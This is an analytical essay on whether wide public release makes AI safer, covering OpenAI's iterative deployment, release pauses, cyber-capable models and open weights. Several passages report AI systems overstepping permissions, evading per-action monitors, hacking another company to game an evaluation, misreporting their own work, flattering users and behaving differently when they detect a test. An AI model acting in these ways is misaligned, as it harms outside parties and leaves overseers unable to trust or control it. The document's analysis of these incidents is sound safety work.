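Waiting for evidence can do more harm than the product would. RAND made this argument for self-driving cars, although its result depended on assuming that wide use would improve them. The FDA partly accepts the argument. It tolerates more uncertainty about drugs for severe diseases that have no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug can also harm patients. But it still requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

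The release-size example shows how to weigh delay against harm. Starting small delays full access by three days if there is no fault, and by seven if there is one. If one release in ten has such a fault, the average delay is 3.4 days, or 340 million uses, and starting small prevents about 4,000 harmful events on average. It is therefore worthwhile if preventing one harmful event matters more than the benefit of 85,000 ordinary uses, which is $8,500 at 10 cents per use. A three-day trial would be justified for a fault that puts people in hospital, but excessive for one that produces rude answers. If users can keep an older version while they wait, they lose only the improvement, so the case for starting small is stronger.

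### The cases may have been chosen because they ended badly

Leaded gasoline and cigarettes are famous because they did enormous damage. If 100 industries had claimed that their products were becoming safer and only five had been badly wrong, historians would still write mostly about those five. The cases therefore can't show how often such claims are false, or that a new claim is probably false.

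The tests do not depend on how many industries are honest. A two-year study, for example, cannot detect harm that takes ten years to appear. The successful cases of vaccination, LoJack and Waymo also shaped the tests, because they show what good evidence looks like.

Tests derived from a set of cases will fit those cases. A fairer trial would have reviewers apply the tests to claims not used to derive them, using only the evidence available at the time, and then compare the verdicts with what happened later. Until someone does this, it is unclear how well the verdicts predict harm.

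The study by Downing and colleagues offers a partial check because it followed all 222 new drugs approved in a decade, not a selection of scandals. Over a median of 11.7 years, 68 percent had no new safety event of the kinds the researchers counted, and only three were withdrawn. Products that pass strict testing before sale usually seem to hold up fairly well, but this is little evidence about products that never had to pass such tests.

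### AI may differ from all of these products

Some of the differences favour AI developers, who can record how people use a system and change it for everyone within a day or so, whereas a car company may have to bring vehicles in for repair. But a fault in a widely used model reaches all its users at once. Attackers can also search for faults and exploit them repeatedly, so harm may grow much faster than it would from random faults. The product also keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

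These differences affect how well an AI system does on each test. For instance, fast correction helps with test 7, while frequent updates make slow harm harder to detect under test 4. The differences don't remove the need to count total harm or to compare a wide release with a small one.

The release-size calculation doesn't work if a single failure could be catastrophic. Even the smallest release that is likely to reveal a fault will cause about three harmful events on average. That may be acceptable for a bad answer or a minor crash, but not if one event could kill thousands of people. For such risks, developers need evidence that doesn't require the harm to happen first, such as near misses, forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, and attempts by testers to cause the failure under controlled conditions.

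## AI developers: learning from wide release

OpenAI has made the fullest case that releasing AI widely makes it safer. It gives two safety reasons for iterative deployment. The first is that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and the second is that society needs time to adapt to each new level of AI. Real use does reveal such faults, but in OpenAI's best-documented cases a much smaller release, or none, could have revealed them. There is little evidence for or against the second reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive said that AI development itself might have to slow down to give society enough time.

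### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, today's models could teach developers little about AGI's dangers. If AI instead improves in steps, as the company now believes, a fault in this year's model is a preview of a fault in a more powerful one. A developer that kept its models in the laboratory would avoid some minor harm now, but might first discover the fault when it could do far more damage.

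Tests before release can't fully replace the experience gained from wide use, because people use a general-purpose chatbot in ways testers didn't anticipate. Fraudsters look for new scams, and lonely people may treat the chatbot as a friend.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, put more weight on adaptation in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". A school, for example, can hardly write sensible rules about chatbots until its teachers have seen how pupils use them.

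Altman also wrote about iterative deployment, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy". He said that OpenAI must make the systems themselves safe, and he expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepted that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. It said that it might then restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also said it was "open to being wrong" about how progress will unfold.

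OpenAI does not claim that wide release is always safer. Its critics mostly disagree with it about how large a first release should be and who has to prove what beforehand.

### The critics, and how OpenAI could answer

The dispute over proof goes back to GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, releasing a partial version first and the full one months later. In 2025 the company described this as "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap, and Altman has since called the worry "misplaced".

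Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release of GPT-2, rejects this history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said OpenAI had released the model in increments, shared lessons at each step, and not based the plan on a sudden leap. He considered this an early case of iterative deployment, and thought the new account helped shift the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.

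GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake. If a model has a one in ten chance of enabling serious misuse, a developer that releases it gradually will look overcautious nine times out of ten. In this case, the caution meant waiting some months for a model that often became incoherent after a few paragraphs.

OpenAI could answer that it now puts the burden of proof where Brundage wants it. Altman committed to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and to relaxing limits as evidence comes in. He also said that GPT-2 led the company to iterative deployment, an account close to Brundage's. This is a good answer if OpenAI keeps that commitment.

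Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. But OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the past models that were plausibly such jumps. Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, provided that developers also used it to work out when to stop.

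OpenAI could reply that it partly controls the size of the jumps, since it can release intermediate versions. That works for abilities that improve gradually, but less well when a model starts to behave in a new way. For example, when earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and returned to the user, whereas the model whose failures OpenAI reported in July 2026 often kept looking for a way around it. Years of experience with the earlier models would not have taught OpenAI much about this behavior.

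Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. This must be true to some extent, because use can reveal a fault only when someone encounters it. OpenAI's best answer is that it tests models first and that the remaining faults in today's models are mostly mild, but this is more convincing for a release to 10,000 people than for one to 500 million.

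Nolan adds that OpenAI's statement did not mention staged release. That is slightly unfair, since the company did mention trusted users. But it presented restricted access as an option for riskier future models, not as the normal first step.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023) compared AI with medicine, where no company could sell a drug with known safety problems and promise to learn from its customers. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to experiment on informed volunteers first and to bear the burden of proof that their products are safe.

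OpenAI could point out that a drug has a fixed formula and a few approved uses, while a chatbot has many uses and changes every few months, and that even drug trials miss problems. These are good reasons to monitor a model after release, but they don't justify skipping the small trial. Drug developers also learn from use, but they do so in phases of increasing size. After the failed GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase for users who choose to take part, which is close to what Mizrahi had asked for.

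### The flattering update

OpenAI might have caught the flattery in its GPT-4o update of April 2025 before releasing it to the public. It withdrew the update within days. The company already had a rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, had a whole section on flattery. Some of the company's expert testers had also said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good ratings from its small trial instead, which it later described as "the wrong call".

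Wide release therefore confirmed a suspicion that OpenAI had overruled. A test for flattery might have caught the problem without any users. The company has since added such tests and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users like the model. It could have made these improvements without a wide release.

Users' feedback may also have helped cause the fault. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

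*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general form of this problem. The researchers gave a small language model 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle, kept only its correct solutions, and trained the next version on those. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks as the original in two of the puzzles, and five times as many in the third. The researchers also proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Here, kept answers get a reward of 1 and discarded answers get 0.

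In the experiment, a program checked the solutions. After a public release, users do the selecting when they decide which answers to post online, where developers later collect training data. Nobody has written down what the users are rewarding. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of flattering and frank answers, and that users keep 60 percent of the flattering ones and 40 percent of the frank ones. If the next model reproduces the mix that users kept, the ratio of flattering to frank answers grows by a factor of 1.5 with each generation:

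ratio after five generations = 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6

About 88 percent of answers would then be flattering. More users would not correct this, because they would add more of the same signal.

Corrêa and colleagues measured planning, not flattery or safety, and developers can filter their data. The study is evidence that selection by users could change a model substantially and possibly work against its safety training, but not that this has already made a released model more dangerous.

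### Users in distress

The strongest argument for learning from wide use concerns people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, notes that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that number, the percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

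Any population of that size includes many people in crisis, so these numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. But its answers could make that distress worse. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain the model and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that answers fell short of its standards 65 to 80 percent less often than with the version released in August 2025. If the rate fell by 65 percent, total failures would also have fallen unless use almost tripled. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o.

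The new model probably gives better answers. But OpenAI both wrote the standards and measured the results, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The company also counted bad answers rather than people harmed, so it is unclear how much harm the update prevented.

A smaller release would have included such users. Among 30,000 typical users, about 21 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and 45 would show signs of suicidal planning. Serious injuries are much rarer. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in 1,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be one in 1.4 million users, and a small trial would probably miss it. But OpenAI can look for dangerous answers without waiting for an injury. Clinicians can judge the answers that those 21 people received, or write difficult conversations and test the model on them, as they did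 in 2025.

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Wide use taught the company this, and a trial in 2022 could not have, because people had not yet formed the habit. But OpenAI could also have learned it by following a sample of willing users for several years, since detecting the change depended more on time than on having hundreds of millions of users.

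The correction was also slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not add emotional reliance on the chatbot, or mental health emergencies such as psychosis, to its standard tests until October 2025. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. Flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model, but dependence on a chatbot develops in private and may take months.

### Failures inside the company

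OpenAI discovered the unwanted behaviour it reported in July 2026 when its own staff used a model built for long tasks. The company's safety controls mostly judged one action at a time. This model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something its users had not approved, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole series.

To check the repair, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It also saw no serious evasion for several weeks after restoring limited access. These results are encouraging, but a repair can be expected to do well on the cases that prompted it. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem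 may leave the cause in place, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, 2026).

Limited use can also harm outsiders, so a small release protects the public only if the developer can contain the model. The same month, the public learned that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

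### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without the user's permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The company's researchers found both faults in internal testing, without releasing the model to the public.

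OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling a product that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. It could also argue that iterative deployment made the cancellation possible, because it had learned from earlier failures what to test for. That is plausible, especially since the July failures also involved a model exceeding its permissions. But those failures occurred during limited internal use, not wide release.

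Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects to a private company making it. Competitors, which may be less careful, gain customers whenever OpenAI delays. Jackson also notes that OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model, so it still has to repair the faults.

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had gone on sale earlier that month. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Specialist testers made this finding after the wide release, but they could have done the same work before it.

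Some faults may still appear only at large scale. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tests of a single AI agent can't always predict how a group will behave, and that the group's size can change the outcome. A developer could first run thousands of agents together in a closed environment, but the public internet will contain agents from many companies, and no developer can fully reproduce that mix.

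### Slowing down

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk.

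OpenAI used the slowdown to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring to more of its training. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI told newsletter readers that it was not pausing all research, training or products. GPT-6 Astra went on sale the next month.

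A second pause followed in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume training only with additional safeguards and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

These pauses reveal a gap in the argument for learning from wide release. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Lessons from a model's public use may help make the next one safer, but they come too late to prevent harm that model does before outsiders can use it.

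Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until its filters against misuse improve. This nearly reverses the argument for wide release, because the safeguard has to come first. Anthropic still expects to learn from the models during the pause, so the pause will also test how much a developer can learn without use by the general public.

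Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also delayed the first and largest stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

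The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed these steps but thought they did not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it and other companies have not stopped.

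### Whether wide release gives society time

Frequent releases do give people earlier notice of what AI can do. Suppose capability grows steadily and a company releases its latest model once a year. The public's version is, on average, six months behind the company's newest model. With monthly releases the gap is about two weeks, so people see new abilities about five and a half months sooner on average.

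Releasing AI models in smaller steps does not reduce how much AI capabilities improve in a year. If schools need two years to adapt to each year's progress, they fall further behind whether releases are small and frequent or large and infrequent.

Wide release can also speed up the progress that society has to adapt to. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in interest in AI and spending on it. OpenAI makes a similar point in its newsletter as a business argument, saying that broad access brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power and research that produce more capable AI. In the example above, monthly releases would leave society with less time if they brought a dangerous ability forward by more than five and a half months. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

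After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that developers may have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society has enough time to harden itself against new capabilities. His remark is consistent with the view that gradual release is better than sudden, but it suggests that gradual release may not be enough.

Adapting to a product does not always make people safer. People adapted to ChatGPT partly by relying on it for personal advice, which made a fault like flattery more dangerous.

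### Applying the eight tests

| Test | Use reveals faults | Society adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and failure level stated in advance | Partly: OpenAI sets a bar for each model, but not for wide release as a policy | No |
| 2. New users and non-users counted | No: OpenAI counts bad answers, not everyone harmed | No |
| 3. Compared with the best alternative | No: nobody has compared wide release with staged release | No: the usual comparison is with a sudden leap |
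| 4. Could detect rare or slow harm | Rare harm in part, slow harm poorly | No |
| 5. More users teach more | Not in these four cases | Partly: some habits and institutions change only with wide use |
| 6. Outsiders can see the data and publish | Mostly no | Partly: outsiders can study schools, jobs and fraud |
| 7. Someone can stop the product, and has | Yes, though mainly the company itself | Partly: a company can delay a model but cannot undo people's dependence on it |
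| 8. The company bears the cost | Partly, through lawsuits and lost sales | Mostly no |

The claim that use reveals faults is *not shown* as an argument for wide release. Real use does reveal faults that tests miss, and OpenAI has repeatedly stopped or withdrawn models, which Ethyl did not do with its product after 1926. But the claim fails test 5, because fewer users, better tests or a longer trial could probably have revealed the problem in each of the four cases. By the release-size calculation, the extra users then mostly add harm.

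The four cases are a small, non-random sample. OpenAI may have found many rare faults that attracted no attention because it fixed them quickly. It could settle much of this by publishing how many times people had used a model before anyone noticed each fault found after release. If many serious faults appeared only after tens of millions of uses and had done little harm by then, the verdict should change. Embedded assessors (outside experts who work inside the company) could check the records.

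OpenAI has not shown that wide release helps society adapt. It does better on test 5 here, since a whole school system cannot learn to live with a product that only a few volunteers have. The main weakness is on test 3, because OpenAI compares wide release with a sudden leap, which is the worst alternative. A fair comparison would be with slower development, or with early access for those who have the most to prepare, such as people who defend computer networks.

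Researchers could test the claim if developers released a new model in some regions several months before others, as Facebook once spread from college to college. They could then check whether schools in the later regions handled the model better because they had been able to watch schools in the earlier ones. This design would work less well for fraud, because a criminal in a region with the new model can target people anywhere.

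## AI developers: broad access as a defence

In 2026 the leading AI developers began to give people who defend computer networks early access to their strongest models. The claim behind this is that people are safer when many of them have capable AI, because defenders outnumber attackers and no single company or government has all the power. Early access has helped maintainers of important software repair many flaws, although nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented. The case for giving everyone the same abilities is much weaker, because software now becomes safer only as fast as people can repair it, and having more people search for flaws doesn't necessarily speed up repairs.

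### Who makes the claim

OpenAI applied the argument to computer security in its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. Criminals already use AI to write malware and deceptive emails, and even mid-tier models help them. OpenAI expects the most advanced hacking abilities to spread beyond a few American companies soon. It therefore wants trusted defenders "at every level", from federal agencies to small hospitals and water utilities, to get strong models before attackers do.

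OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting such models to a few chosen organisations. Under its approach, users must accept more vetting and monitoring for more powerful models.

OpenAI also wants ordinary people to use AI to protect themselves. It says people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. Like Facebook's count of Safety Check notifications, this figure measures use. The benefit depends on how often ChatGPT was right and how many of the people asking would otherwise have lost money.

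In June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the broader claim that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because concentrated power makes societies fragile (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also want an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary, so they do not expect broad access to be enough.

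Counting software flaws cannot settle a claim about political power. Renting a model to more people spreads power only partly, because a hospital that uses OpenAI's model depends on OpenAI, which can reduce or end its access. The action plan presents these powers as safeguards. They are safeguards, but they also leave the final decision about access with the company.

*Open weights* are published parameters that let anyone run or modify a model, which spreads power further. Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's case for them in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that more people could scrutinise open models, and that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it worked towards superintelligence.

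### From a flaw to an installed fix

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take control of a machine. A person or an AI model has to find the flaw, and someone has to check that it is real. The software's maintainers then write and test a fix, called a *patch*, which everyone who runs the software has to install. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw independently, or study the patch to learn what it repairs and then attack people who haven't installed it.

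Having more defenders than attackers does not determine whether flaws are patched before they are exploited. A single attacker can exploit a flaw on every unpatched machine. If a hundred defenders find the same flaw, it still needs only one patch, and the maintainers have a hundred reports to read.

A tool that helps both sides equally can even favour attackers. Suppose defenders take 24 months to find a flaw and 3 months to patch it everywhere, while attackers take 30 months to find it and build an attack. AI then makes everything except patching ten times faster:

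| | Defenders finish after | Attackers finish after |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 24 + 3 = 27 months | 30 months |
| AI for both at the same time | 2.4 + 3 = 5.4 months | 3 months |
| AI for defenders three months earlier | 5.4 months | 3 + 3 = 6 months |
| AI for both, and patching takes two weeks | 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 months | 3 months |

Attackers win in the second row because they have nothing to patch. Defenders can regain the lead with a head start of more than 2.4 months or much faster patching. Adding more people who can only search for flaws would help less, because even if they found this one on the first day, patching it would still take as long as the attack.

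### Where repairs get stuck

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave open-source security organisations $4 million in donations, which, unlike the credits, can pay for human work.

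Anthropic used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures for serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had assessed them | 1,752 |
| Assessors confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
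| Assessors confirmed they were serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full assessment, at the maintainers' request. Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. It was still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only completed patches, it leaves out the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished.

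Organisations that could repair their own code did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

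Access for maintainers differs from access for everyone because a maintainer can turn a discovery into a patch that protects every user, including people who have never used AI. Vaccines and hidden car trackers similarly protect people who don't have them. Most other people who find a flaw can only report it and wait for a patch. However, the result for Opus 4.7 does support fairly broad access, because that model was already on general release. A less capable model available to many companies may repair more software than the best model available to only a few.

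By October the number of known flaws was far larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found through Anthropic's efforts were serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

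There is much less information about repairs. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 2,736 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 202, or about 7 percent, were marked as fixed. Todd divides the same 202 by all 26,153 of Anthropic's findings to get 0.8 percent, but that total includes flaws that had not reached the ledger, so the lower rate is a weaker measure of how quickly maintainers work.

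Attackers seem to have used few of these flaws. Garrity found that they had exploited 2 of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing. In VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall. This is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret.

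Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" when it announced free scans for open-source projects in October.

### The cost of hurried patching

In November 2026 a series of outages disrupted American aviation, banking and communications. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other sources attributed the agency's outage to patching flaws in PHP, a programming language.

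In *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Starks (2026) describes a congressional hearing where officials repeatedly cited patching as a cause of the outages. They did not say that AI had found the patched flaws, and they had seen no evidence of a cyberattack. Clayton testified that the incidents were unrelated to one another.

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said AI was creating enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that banks and the agency blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Hurried patching therefore likely contributed to some of the outages, but the public evidence doesn't show how many, or how much of the hurry was due to AI.

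More patches can cause more outages even if engineers test each one as carefully as before. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 100 patches in a month then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one outage. With 500 patches the chance is 39 percent, or 63 percent if hurried testing doubles the risk of each patch. A fivefold increase is realistic for some products. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual.

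Representative Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, defended the "breakneck pace" of patching as vital. He may well be right, since a successful attack can do more damage than an outage. But the total harm includes outages caused by patching, and some organisations will have more of them than others. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. A longer head start would help here too, by giving engineers time to test patches before installing them.

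### What the developers released

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot made very different choices in 2026:

| | Who could use the hacking abilities | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security customers at first | Vetting, monitoring and approved networks |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced blocking | Approved applicants in three tiers | Vetting, monitoring and limits that vary by tier |
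| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who downloads the weights | Removal of cyberattack material from training |

OpenAI took a fairly open approach early in the year, when it planned to offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It was stricter in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical", its highest level of hacking ability. At first it gave the model only to a select group from Daybreak Red, its programme for customers who simulate attacks, but it promised access to the whole programme within weeks.

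Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that they also built working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the software underlying many servers, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known. Users need to install patches quickly because a capable model can turn a known flaw into an attack on machines that still have it.

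OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets its user has permission to attack. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which the model has a difficult assignment and is surrounded by other services that are easy to break into. Without safety instructions, it attacked those services in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. This is a large improvement in obedience, but it offers no protection against a customer who lies about having permission.

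Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, except on long tasks, where Cyber was stronger. Astra was already on sale to the public, so much of public protection depends on restrictions that stop ordinary customers from using some of its abilities.

Anthropic widened access to Glasswing by adding about 150 organisations in June, and merged it with a second programme in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work because the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. Small hospitals, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for the Defense tier. The Red Team tier is open only to organisations and permits authorised attacks. The Specialized tier is for those who test systems such as power grids.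 It has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government.

Anthropic's own tests show how much the tiers differ. In simulated multi-stage attacks, its safeguards blocked the public model every time and the Defense tier in 46 of 50 trials. They blocked none of the Red Team trials, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware, but for most attacks, safety there depends on choosing honest customers and noticing when somebody misuses an account.

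Keeping attackers out becomes harder as access widens. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is about 5 percent a year. With 200 it is 18 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Monitoring can limit the damage, but each new organisation should add enough protection to justify the risk. The maintainer of a widely used program probably adds enough, but the thousandth company to search that program for flaws may not.

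Moonshot could not vet anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Removing cyberattack material from training lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

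### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company hosts a model, it can block a user or withdraw a dangerous version. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them to offline computers, as Forkast notes of Kimi K3. The company can then neither see nor stop what they do there. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, but someone with the right data could still teach the model the missing skills.

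The UK's AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with growing hacking abilities, according to The Decoder. The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for the best open model as of June.

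If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, vetted access can give defenders roughly that much of a head start. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that many other systems stay unpatched for months or years. Defenders of those systems would lose the race in the earlier example.

Supporters of open weights could reply that one more release adds little risk if attackers already have something similar. This is a good defence of releasing a model no more capable than existing open ones, but not one that greatly improves what attackers can get. The argument also becomes circular if every developer relies on the others to publish first.

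Advocates of broad access have a stronger argument about dependence. Fortune (2026) observed that by limiting Mythos, Anthropic was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed. A defender with its own copy of a model cannot lose access in a commercial or political dispute, and does not have to send secret code to another company. Anthropic requires approved organisations to let it retain data, though it planned an alternative. A foreign electricity company that applies for the Specialized tier also needs a review involving the US government.

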